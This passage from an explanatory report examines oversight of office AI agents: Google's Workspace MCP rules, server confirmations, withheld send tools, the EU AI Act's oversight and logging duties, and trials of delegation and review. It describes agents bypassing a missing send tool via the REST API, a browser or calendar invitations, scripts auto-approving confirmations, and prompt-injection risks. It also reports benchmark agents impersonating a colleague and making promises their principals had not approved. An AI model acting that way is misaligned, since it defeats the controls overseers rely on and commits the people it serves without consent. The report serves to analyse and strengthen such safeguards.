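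| 1 April 2027 | Google charges for paid MCP use from the first call | Announced |

*Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1* (gabrielanhaia, 2026), a post on a developers' site, is the source of the April date. Smith treats the whole Addendum as not yet in effect. The Addendum also allows developers to process Workspace data only for tasks that the user has authorised. They must delete the data when the user disconnects and may not train models on it. Google can also require them to delete search indexes and user profiles built from the data after 30 days, so an assistant with a long-term memory of someone's inbox would have to rebuild that memory every month.

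### One request, from declaration to log

Suppose Kim Osei's firm uses Google Workspace and her agent is answering the sales enquiry from Dana Reyes. The agent's developer has already registered the software with Google as an OAuth client, the entry that identifies an application when it requests access, and ticked a checkbox there to declare it an AI agent. Osei then signed in and granted the agent access to her mail and calendar.

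The agent can then choose only from the tools that each Google server lists. Google's *MCP Reference* describes the preview version of the Gmail list, which includes a tool that adds a label to a message. The agent must supply the message's ID, which it gets by searching the mailbox or opening a thread, and the fixed list of tools doesn't stop it from supplying the wrong ID.

The table below shows which of the eight calls could go through Google's servers at launch, assuming the firm's team channel is in Google Chat.

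| Steps in the sales enquiry | Google server | Possible at launch? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: search mail, read thread | Gmail | Yes |
| 3 and 6: look up and update the customer record | None | Outside Google's rule |
| 4 and 5: check calendar, create event | Calendar | Yes |
| 7: post to the team channel | Chat | Yes |
| 8: send reply | Gmail | Draft only, except for selected partners |

Developers must screen the text going to and from the model for malicious content and prompt injection. They can use Google's Model Armor service or another method, provided they document it so that users can accept the risk. Model Armor can block a call or a response that matches its filters. The example configuration in Google's security guide filters for malicious links and dangerous content, so it would not catch a polite reply sent to the wrong customer.

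Google's setup guide also advises against having an agent process email from unverified sources. A sales team can't follow that advice, because new enquiries come from strangers.

Workspace already lets administrators block an application outright or restrict the data it can reach. Google Cloud policies control the use of MCP tools across an organisation or a single project, and administrators can make Model Armor's filters a minimum for every MCP call in a project. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) also describes Agent Gateway, a Google Cloud product for applying security controls to agents. All of these controls act on applications, tools or types of content, so they can't be used to determine whether Osei meant Marlow Packaging or Marlow Packing.

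Finally, Google records the call in Workspace's OAuth log, along with the application and the user. If the agent has its own client entry, an investigator can distinguish a draft the agent created from one Osei wrote herself.

The record of what the agent read may be less complete. According to Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), the MCP tools return summaries instead of raw data, which makes them cheaper and faster. If a summary left out the sentence in which Reyes named her company, the agent could pick the wrong customer record even if it read the summary correctly. An investigator would need both the summary and the original email to discover the omission.

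### Confirmation that starts at the server

Google includes user confirmations in its MCP servers, and its developer guides cover approvals through "form elicitation". Elicitation is the part of MCP that lets a server request information from the user through the agent's software, which MCP calls the client. For a reply to Reyes, it would work like this:

1. The agent calls the send tool with a recipient and a text.
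2. The server holds the email and sends the client a message and a short form.
3. The client pauses the agent and shows the form to Osei.
4. Osei accepts, declines or closes the form.
5. The client returns her answer, and the server sends the email only if she accepted.

*MCP Elicitations in Codex CLI* (2026) describes the third step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex displays the form in the terminal and checks the answer against the form's rules before returning it. The fields accept only simple values, such as text, a number, yes or no, or a choice from a list, because the designers intended them for quick confirmations.

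The server holds the email whichever agent requested it, so unlike an ordinary approval prompt, this check doesn't depend on each developer remembering to build it. If the server builds the message from the call it receives, the form can also show the actual recipient instead of the agent's description.

But under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), the client controls the interaction with the user, so the server can't verify that a person gave the answer it receives. Claude Code lets users set up hooks that answer these forms automatically, according to *elicitation forms and confirmations*, part of the documentation for the developer toolkit django-stateless-mcp. Someone tired of confirming every email could use a script to approve them, and Google would still record each one as confirmed.

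Some clients can't show the form. The same documentation calls elicitation the most unevenly adopted part of the MCP specification, and lists Claude Code as supporting it and Claude's web app as lacking support. A server connected to a client without elicitation has to either refuse the action or run it without confirmation. A firm should test which happens by having its own agent send an email to the firm's own address. If the server runs the action, the firm depends entirely on the agent's own approval settings.

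MCP has a second mode, in which the server sends the user to a web page. This would be harder to automate because the answer doesn't pass through the client. Under the specification, this mode is meant for sensitive interactions. It would suit irreversible actions such as sending external email, but opening a page for each message would be slow, and people who approve forms by reflex would probably approve web pages the same way.

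### A missing tool as a safeguard

When Google made the Gmail server generally available, the server could search and read mail, create drafts, apply labels, and move messages to trash or spam. It couldn't send, reply to or forward messages. Osei's agent could draft the reply to Reyes, but Osei would have to open the draft in Gmail and send it.

Withholding the send tool is a much stronger control than instructing an agent to wait. Summer Yue's agent had the tools to delete her mail, so her instruction to wait was the only safeguard. An agent without a send tool cannot send email through that server, even if it forgets every instruction it has received.

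| Control on sending | What has to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to wait | The model retains and follows it | Compaction drops the instruction |
| Confirmation from the server | The client shows the form and a person reads it | A script answers the form |
| No send tool | The agent has no other way to send | The agent puts the text in a calendar invitation |

A draft also gives the person a better view than most approval prompts, because Gmail shows the recipient, the full text and the earlier messages together. Osei could still send it without reading it. In the launch version, the agent couldn't edit a draft, so if Osei asked for a change, it had to create a second draft and leave the first behind, as Smith points out. Someone in a hurry could easily send the wrong one.

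The lack of several other functions also protects users. The Gmail server couldn't change filters or settings, so an agent misled by a malicious email couldn't use it to create a rule forwarding all later messages to an attacker. The Drive server couldn't share files, so an agent couldn't expose a confidential file by changing who could open it. Developers see these gaps as defects, because an agent that writes a report can't share it with the team.

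The limits didn't cover every harmful action. The Chat server could send messages, so an agent could have made Shane Mac's mistake of posting private data to the wrong channel. An agent could also have moved much of Yue's inbox to the trash. Tool names don't reliably indicate these risks. The preview reference lists "TRASH" among the labels an agent can use, so a tool that appears only to label messages may be able to discard them.

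A missing tool also does not narrow the permission the user has granted. Gmail's standard permission for composing mail covers both drafting and sending. An agent that holds this permission and can run its own commands might bypass the MCP server and send through the REST API. After 1 February that would break Google's terms, but the email would still go out. An agent that operates a web browser could press Gmail's Send button. A firm that wants its agents to draft emails but not send them has to block these routes as well, and should check what Google's command-line tool allows.

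The list of tools can also change. On 27 November, three days after the launch, Kowalski (2026, *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations*) reported that the Gmail server was adding tools for sending, replying and forwarding, along with four mailbox tools. Kowalski covers the permissions these tools need and how calls count against the free quota, which suggests that Google intends them for ordinary developers. But Google's documentation had already mentioned sending tools that only partners could use, so the new documentation doesn't prove that everyone can use these. Developers can check whether they have access by requesting the server's current tool list.

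Google presents such changes as an advantage, because agents that look up their tools at run time get improvements automatically. But if a firm relies on the lack of a send tool as its safeguard, an automatic update could remove that safeguard without anyone at the firm deciding to. It is safer for the firm to keep its own list of allowed tools in the agent's software, so that a new send tool stays unavailable until someone at the firm adds it.

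### The dispute over partner access

The public Gmail server could only draft emails, but Anthropic's Workspace connector for Claude was advertised as able to send, reply and forward. The connector could also move and trash files in Drive, which the public server couldn't. Smith notes that Google had not said who qualified as a partner or when others would get the same tools. A user could give an independent developer's agent the same permission, and the agent could still be limited to drafts.

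Google justifies the new arrangements on grounds of trust and control. Thota and Calder, two of its executives, cite its record of protecting 4 billion users and 13 million organisations. Extra checks for companies whose agents can send email are reasonable in principle, because a badly built agent can harm people who never chose to use it. But that argument supports partner access only if Google selects partners based on how safely their agents work. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Google chose its partners for safety or for commercial reasons.

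Google also has a competing product, its own assistant Gemini, which works inside Workspace. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the new rule a "toll gate" and expects it to start a negotiation over who gets paid. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the controls could make it harder to build agents that use their business data.

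The charges matter more for constant monitoring than for short jobs. Parekh puts them at $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests for large users. If each tool call counts as one request, the six calls in the sales enquiry that involve Google's programs would cost at most 0.3 cents. An agent that checked a mailbox once a minute would make 43,200 requests in a 30-day month, which would cost $4.32 to $21.60 per mailbox. At launch the Gmail server had no notifications for new mail, so an agent that relied on it had to keep checking.

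Small developers have fewer ways round these problems. A large company can negotiate for partner access, while a small one whose product needs a missing function must leave that function out or break the terms by using the REST API. If the sending tools are now open to everyone, the most serious complaint is much weaker. Others remain, such as the lack of filters and attachment downloads, and Google can still decide which developers get the next sensitive tool first.

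### Undeclared agents and the rest of the chain

Classification starts with the developer's declaration, so a developer who leaves the box unticked can present an agent as an ordinary application, at least until Google notices. The ban on disguising agents gives Google grounds to punish such a developer. A legitimate company with paying customers therefore has good reason to comply, but someone who builds an agent to steal data does not. The rule is better at limiting honest mistakes than at stopping attackers, and an administrator can't assume that every client without the declaration is free of AI.

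The log has a similar gap. Google can record that the agent read Reyes's email, created the event and drafted the reply, but not that it opened and changed the wrong customer record in steps 3 and 6, because those steps take place in another company's database. A firm therefore still has to join Google's log to the others with a trace identifier or keep the full trace in the agent's own software.

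More detailed logging on Google's side would not fill that gap, because the firm would still have no record of which customer the agent looked up. With logging switched on, Model Armor stores everything that passes through it, which could include the whole of Reyes's email, so the firm could end up with several copies of a customer's message. Google warns that this logging may expose sensitive information, and that in regions where Model Armor isn't available, screening may break rules about where data must stay.

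## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight and logs

Microsoft and Google largely decide which approvals and records their products offer. The European Union's AI Act sets legal minimums for human oversight and logs, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and the EU has postponed those rules until 2 December 2027. An agent that filters job applications will usually be high-risk, while one that answers sales enquiries usually will not, even if they work in the same mailbox and calendar.

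The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it at work. If Kim Osei's firm uses a Microsoft agent, Microsoft is the provider and the firm is the deployer.

### What applies now and what the EU has postponed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of the articles on logs, oversight and deployers.

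| Provision | Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers support their staff's understanding of AI | Applies, in a weaker form since July |
| Article 50(1) | Providers ensure that people know they are dealing with AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Providers add machine-readable marks to generated content, including text | Applies, since 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market in August |
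| Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Logs, human oversight and deployers' duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

Some hiring agents will be exempt from the high-risk duties even then. The duties will apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.) Developers often replace an agent's model or add tools, and the amendment doesn't settle whether such an update counts as a significant change.

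### A mail assistant

A system is high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment. Answering a customer's enquiry, booking a call and updating a customer record are not on the list. If the firm also had its agent assess the creditworthiness of private customers, the system would be high-risk, because that use is listed.

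The intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, contracts and advertising. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Many agents sold as able to do any office task could therefore be high-risk unless their providers rule out uses such as ranking applicants.

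The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor.

A deployer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. Suppose Osei's firm sets up its mail agent to rank job applicants, even though the provider has clearly excluded hiring. The European Commission points out that a firm that changes a system's purpose in this way may take on the provider's duties. Under the July amendment, a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to help the firm or hand over its technical documentation. The firm would have to show that the system complies without knowing much about how it works.

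### An agent that filters job applications

Suppose the firm advertises a job and receives 200 applications by email. An agent acknowledges each one, copies the CVs into a database, ranks the applicants and arranges interviews with the top ten.

Annex III covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only a limited task, such as a narrow procedural step or preparation for someone else's assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate traits such as performance or reliability. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, covers all four of the agent's tasks.

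| Task on its own | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge applications | Exempt | No influence on who is selected |
| Organise CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | Limited function with no material effect on selection |
| Rank applicants | High-risk | The ranking is a main input to the decision |
| Schedule interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |

But the agent performs all four tasks in one chain. Under the draft guidelines, linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, and the exemption doesn't cover the agent's harmless steps. A firm could keep the scheduling outside the high-risk class by handling it with a separate tool whose output isn't used in the selection.

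Adding an approval prompt doesn't take an agent out of the high-risk class. The Commission treats a tool that ranks job candidates as high-risk even when recruiters can override every recommendation, because human involvement doesn't change what the tool is for. The type of involvement matters only as evidence that the tool's task is procedural or preparatory.

Annex III also classes as high-risk those systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or allocate tasks based on their behaviour. One of the Commission's examples is a law firm's system that assigns work partly according to how promptly lawyers answer email. An agent with access to the firm's mailboxes could easily calculate those response times. A system that checks parcels for labelling mistakes is not covered, because it helps workers with their tasks and any monitoring of them is incidental.

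If a firm used an AI system to score employees from the logs of their work with agents, the scoring system could itself be high-risk under the Act.

### The duties for high-risk systems

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the Act lists what the logs must include at a minimum, such as who verified each result. It has no such list for hiring systems, so it doesn't expressly require their logs to name the person who approved a rejection.

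Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples apply them to the hiring agent.

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot anomalies | Notice that a search limit hid half of the applications |
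| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Keep checking after a month of sensible rankings |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know what a score of 72 measures |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it at all | Put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene or stop the system, so that it halts in a safe state | Halt a batch of rejection emails |

The requirement for a stop control would have ruled out some designs described earlier, such as those where a typed message waits in a queue until the agent finishes its run. The "safe state" is harder to define for office work. If the overseer stops the agent after it has rejected 30 of 60 applicants, the other 30 are still waiting for an answer and the first 30 may have been rejected by mistake. The system would have to show which emails had gone out and hold the rest.

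Under Article 26, a firm that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system, stop using it if it appears to present a serious enough risk, and keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The firm must also tell applicants when it uses such a system to make or support decisions about them.

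### One action or the whole chain

The Act requires oversight of the "system" and doesn't mention individual tool calls. The July amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, and adds no oversight duties for agents.

The most natural reading is that the overseer must be able to supervise the whole chain of actions. The draft guidelines treat linked actions as one system for classification, so it would be odd to separate them for oversight. Single approval prompts also don't show the errors that matter most in hiring. A prompt such as "Send rejection to applicant 41?" looks routine, but the mistake may be in a ranking the agent made twenty calls earlier.

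If an agent systematically ranks women lower, a reviewer who reads the complete trace of a single application may see nothing wrong. The pattern appears only when somebody compares many applicants, so a firm that wants to detect discrimination needs statistics as well as traces.

Control over individual actions still matters because the overseer must be able to reverse an output, and nobody can recall a rejection email that an applicant has read. In practice, the provider would have to hold irreversible actions until the overseer had reviewed the ranking behind them. The Act doesn't prescribe this design, but the Commission must issue guidelines on the oversight articles and could clarify the point there.

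### Logs spread over several suppliers

The hiring agent's history could be split between a model provider, the company that runs the harness, a mail provider and an applicant database. The Act requires the provider and the deployer each to keep only the logs under their control. It doesn't require anyone to combine those logs or pass on a shared trace identifier, so an investigator could face the same gaps as in the sales enquiry.

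Article 25(4) partly fills this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The July amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A provider could use the agreement to require suppliers to keep trace identifiers and share log entries after an incident.

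The article covers suppliers whose products the provider uses or integrates in its system. It is less clear whether this includes a mailbox that the deployer already had and later connected to the agent. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. An open-source MCP server could therefore handle every call to the applicant database without its developers having to agree to anything.

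The six-month minimum also limits how quickly a firm can delete records to protect privacy. But Article 12 doesn't require the full text of every email, so a firm could probably delete message text sooner, provided people can still identify risks from the remaining log.

### A person who approves nearly everything

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum refusal rate, so a high approval rate alone can't prove a breach. The Act requires the provider only to *enable* people to stay aware of over-reliance. A provider could try to satisfy this with an on-screen warning, which would probably do little to stop people approving actions by reflex.

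A deployer has a weaker case that it complies with Article 26 if its reviewers have no time to read what they approve. The article requires that reviewers have support as well as training and authority, and a recruiter with ten seconds for each applicant is unlikely to have enough support.

The Commission's examples suggest that authorities will consider how human review works in practice, not just whether it formally exists. In one, an AI system flags job applicants as high-risk, and employers may exclude them before anyone reads their files. In another, drivers can appeal against pay set by an algorithm but rarely succeed. Both examples concern how AI systems are classified under the Act, so they don't determine whether a firm has complied with Article 14. But the Commission based both on what happened in practice, and it would make little sense for authorities to ignore that when judging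 the oversight itself.

To defend its oversight, a firm would need better evidence than a log of approvals. It could record how long reviewers spent, how often they changed a ranking and how many planted errors they caught.

Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, so the firm can use an automatic check to support the recruiter but not to replace her, even though Anthropic's check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The requirement is still defensible for hiring, because an automatic check might share the ranking agent's biases. But the firm has to make the recruiter's oversight effective, since the law only guarantees that a person is there.

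### Telling outsiders that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 is the part of the Act most likely to affect the sales enquiry today, because it applies whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. It has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) confirms. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that, by the time the interaction begins, they know they are dealing with AI. The Commission's guidelines name AI agents as an example of such systems, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

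Paul Weiss, another law firm, explains that disclosure is not required where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This exception would rarely apply to an agent that writes from Osei's account and signs with her name. If that agent answers Dana Reyes by itself, it should tell her in the first email that the message comes from an AI system.

The answer is probably different if the agent only drafts the reply and Osei reads and sends it, because Reyes is then dealing with Osei. Google's original draft-only Gmail server would usually have led to this arrangement. The difficult case is when the agent sends the email after Osei clicks "Approve" without reading it. Her approval makes the exchange look like one between two people, but Reyes is in effect corresponding with an agent.

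The duty falls on the provider, so a firm should check that its own email templates don't remove the notice. The machine-readable marks required by Article 50(2) do not replace the notice, because Reyes would not see them.

### Singapore's guidance

Singapore published guidance for agents instead of a law. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, presents the framework as the first comprehensive guide for organisations that deploy agents. According to FutureCIO, the framework recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and defining significant checkpoints that require human approval. It also warns that users may over-trust a system that has been reliable, as Fintech News Singapore reports. Summer Yue's weeks of success with a toy inbox illustrate this risk.

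The EU's high-risk rules depend on an agent's purpose, so they normally wouldn't cover the agent handling the sales enquiry, even if it could email every customer. Singapore's framework starts with what the agent can do, so sending an external email is an obvious place for a checkpoint. Singapore's approach suits office agents better, because their worst accidents often come from ordinary tasks. But the framework is voluntary, while a European employer with a high-risk hiring agent will have to provide oversight from December 2027.

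In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore and agreed on ten principles for managing agents. They listed human oversight, the ability to interrupt an agent, and the ability to understand what it is doing as separate principles. A system may have an approval prompt but lack the other two abilities. For example, a recruiter may be able to refuse the next email but not stop the batch or see how the agent ranked the applicants. The participants also concluded that no single company can make agents reliable and secure, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects.

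## What happens to office work when agents act faster than people can review

An agent can work through a sales enquiry in about a minute, but somebody then has to check the result or decide not to. How much office work agents take over depends on how long people spend instructing them, checking their work and fixing their mistakes. Field experiments have measured parts of this trade-off, first for an AI assistant and more recently for an agent that talks to customers.

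### A trial of an office assistant in 66 firms

The largest trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot between September 2023 and October 2024, when it could summarise email threads, draft replies and take meeting notes but did not carry out sequences of actions. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half, chosen at random, received Copilot. Microsoft's programs recorded how long each person spent on email, meetings and documents.

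| Measure | Average before the trial | Effect of having access | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours a week | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 hours a week | 1.4 hours more | 4.0 hours more |
| Email threads answered | 13.6 a week | No significant change | No significant change |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours a week | No significant change | No significant change |
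| Time to finish a document with several authors | 288 hours | 42 hours less | 73 hours less |
| Documents completed | 0.76 a week | No significant change | No significant change |

"Regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The last column is calculated as if regular users accounted for the whole difference between the two groups, so its figures are too high if occasional users also saved time. The companion report *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) counts only time spent reading email, and estimates that Copilot users saved just over half an hour a week.

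Workers using Copilot answered about as many email threads as before in less time, but spent just as long in meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own but need their coworkers' agreement to change meetings, and few of the participants' coworkers had Copilot. The trial did not record what anyone wrote, so it can't show whether the faster replies were as good. It also can't show how much checking an agent needs, because people using Copilot still did the work themselves.

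### An agent that talks to customers at Alibaba

The best field experiment on an agent that acts comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer service workers on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Of these, 302 chosen at random supervised an agent that answered customers directly, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The agent took only standardised questions, and its supervisors still answered the rest.

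Supervisors could watch the agent's chats and take over at any point. They didn't have time to watch every chat, so Alibaba also had software monitor them all and pass risky ones to a person.

For the standardised questions, average chat time fell by 16.8%, but customers' ratings also fell, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Results differed greatly between the chats the agent finished and those a person took over. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from the start.

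| How the chat ended | Share of the agent's chats | Chat time | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished it alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower |
| Software passed on a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No significant change |
| Software passed on an unhappy customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower |
| The supervisor decided to take over | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower |

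People took over from the agent in 65% of its chats, and those chats lasted longer than similar ones that a person handled from the start. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the agent was more likely to finish easy chats and matching can't fully account for how hard a chat was. Chat length also isn't the same as working time, since each person handled about three chats at once.

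Human help can fail when it comes late. The software usually detected the unhappy customers' frustration only towards the end of a chat, and the people who took over at that point replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. These customers were also six percentage points more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem. Supervisors who used their own judgement stepped in earlier and got better results.

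The experiment also found that supervisors' other chats became 1.8% shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher, apparently because the supervisors switched between customers less often. Measuring only the agent's own chats would miss this benefit. Across all chats, average time fell by 3.2% with no significant change in quality.

A message to a customer cannot be taken back, so this evidence is closer to office email than most evidence from coding agents. But the agent dates from 2024, and a current one would probably hand over fewer chats.

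*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving. It compares users of the AI company Perplexity's search product with users of its agent who made nearly identical requests, and estimates that the agent cut the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36. People chose which product to use, so the agent's users may have differed in other ways. The agent users' follow-up requests shifted towards verifying and extending its work, which suggests that checking becomes a larger part of the job.

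*Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial listed on the AEA RCT Registry, is closer to the office tools in question. Researchers at Harvard Business School planned it for February 2026 to compare agents that staff build from local knowledge with a centrally built agent and with ordinary Copilot. The registry entry reports no results.

### Tests of whole jobs

Researchers have also tested how much of a job agents can do without help. These tests include colleagues or whole paid projects, unlike the simulated mailboxes of WorkBench and EmailBench.

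*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with its own file storage, project boards and chat program. Its 175 tasks cover software, project management, administration, personnel and finance, and some require the agent to message colleagues played by a language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, completed 30.3% of the tasks, at an average cost of about $4 each. Agents did worse at administration and finance than at programming. One agent could not find the person it needed to ask, so it gave another user that person's name. A reviewer who saw only the name in the chat could easily have missed the change.

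Those models are now old. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., November 2026) tests current ones on 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations, with colleagues who have their own goals and authority. To pass a workday, an agent has to meet every requirement, including limits on what it may decide, promise or share.

The best agent, Astra 6.2 from OpenAI, passed 68.2% of workdays on a single attempt. It passed 84.0% at least once in three attempts, but only 50.0% all three times. In one task, the agent plays a television programme director who has to move an advertiser's show. In two of three runs, it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. It later tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the advertiser had already read it.

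Across all the models, agents met 92.8% of the technical requirements and 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness. More reasoning reduced failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. An office that switches to a more capable setting may therefore get more finished work without a similar drop in unauthorised promises.

People found the workdays hard too. Professionals who tried them met fewer of the technical requirements than the average agent and did about equally well on discretion. They were at a disadvantage because they were new to each simulated company and the clock ran eight times faster than real time. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so the scores may understate how well agents do on typical days.

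*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of AI agents on real paid work, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes its design. The test uses 240 projects from freelancers, with a median time of 11.5 hours and a median cost of $200. For each project, three trained reviewers vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

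| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% |

GPT-6 Astra is just behind, at 20.83%, on Scale Labs' October 2026 leaderboard. Better models explain only part of the rise since 2025, because the testers also gave agents better software and larger budgets. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a limit per project of $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 for the first agents.

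The index provides little evidence about email and calendar work, because many of its projects are 3D models, videos or designs, and it excludes work that involves direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that agents could do a whole job. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants, but in the index the written brief already specifies this.

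### When delegation saves time

A simple formula shows whether handing over a task saves time:

time saved = time by hand − (instructing + reviewing + chance of error × time to repair)

Here, "chance of error" means the chance that a mistake gets past the reviewer. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, lists similar kinds of effort (specification, supervision and correction) and adds integration, which means fitting the result into other work.

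Suppose Kim Osei takes 12 minutes to handle a sales enquiry by hand. With an agent, she spends 1 minute giving instructions and 3 reviewing its work. If a mistake gets through, she needs another 40 minutes to correct the records and apologise to the customer. In this invented example, the agent saves her 8 minutes when the work is right, but a missed mistake turns that saving into a loss of 32 minutes.

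| Chance that a mistake gets through | Average time for instructing, reviewing and repair | Time saved per enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 20% | 12 minutes | None |
| 30% | 16 minutes | 4 minutes lost |

Osei would find this hard to notice from day to day. With a 30% chance of error, she still saves 8 minutes on each of seven enquiries out of ten, and loses 32 minutes on each of the other three.

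Reviewing saves time only if the reviewer catches enough mistakes. Suppose the agent gets 20% of enquiries wrong, and a mistake that Osei catches before sending takes 4 minutes to fix instead of 40. Each catch saves 36 minutes, so her 3-minute review breaks even if she catches about 42% of the mistakes (3 ÷ (0.2 × 36)). The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* caught and fixed 39% of silent defects. A reviewer with that success rate would save slightly more time by not reviewing.

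*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which small differences in how reliably people check can also move them abruptly between doing the work by hand, delegating it with checks and delegating it without checks. In the example, people who care only about their own time should review every enquiry if they catch 45% of mistakes, but none if they catch 40%.

Better agents make this problem worse. If the agent gets only 5% of enquiries wrong, even a perfect review takes Osei more time than it saves. She saves 9 minutes per enquiry without reviewing and 7.8 minutes with a perfect review. But without review, one customer in twenty receives a mistake, and the formula leaves out the harm to that customer. A firm that measures staff only by the number of enquiries they handle would therefore reward them for not checking.

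For longer jobs, review can take more time than delegation saves. Suppose an agent has a 21% chance, close to the best Remote Labor Index score, of completing an 11.5-hour freelance project, and the client has to redo every failed project from scratch. Delegating saves time on average only if instructing the agent and inspecting its work take less than about 2.4 hours (0.21 × 11.5). Clients can improve the odds by choosing projects that agents do well, such as audio work and report writing.

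The error rate should keep falling, but probably gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on written job tasks. It found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps on particular tasks. If agents follow the same pattern, the tasks worth delegating will change gradually, and a firm will have to repeat the calculation from time to time.

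### When there is too much to read

The formula assumes that somebody has time to review every job. Suppose a firm's agents take 600 actions an hour and one person can check 60. If the agents wait for approval, they run at a tenth of their speed. Otherwise, the reviewer falls behind by 540 actions an hour, and after an eight-hour day would need another 72 hours to catch up.

Someone therefore has to choose what to review. If the 600 actions are eight calls for each of 75 sales enquiries, the choice makes a large difference.

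| What the person reviews | Items an hour | Share covered at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 600 | 10% |
| Only actions that change something | 300 | 20% |
| Only irreversible actions | 150 | 40% |
| One summary for each enquiry | 75 | 80% |

Reading summaries covers the most enquiries, but one minute per summary is optimistic. In the Magentic-UI study, people took about four minutes to judge a finished result. At that speed, the reviewer could read 15 summaries an hour, or 20% of the enquiries. The approval experiments also suggest that people become less reliable the longer they review.

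A firm could instead have software rank the work by risk and show the reviewer the top 60 actions. If 12 of the 600 actions are serious mistakes, a random sample of 60 would contain about one on average. A good ranking might put nine in the top 60. But the reviewer would never see the other three, so nobody would learn what kinds of mistakes the ranking misses. Using ten of the 60 checks on randomly chosen actions would gradually reveal those kinds of mistakes.

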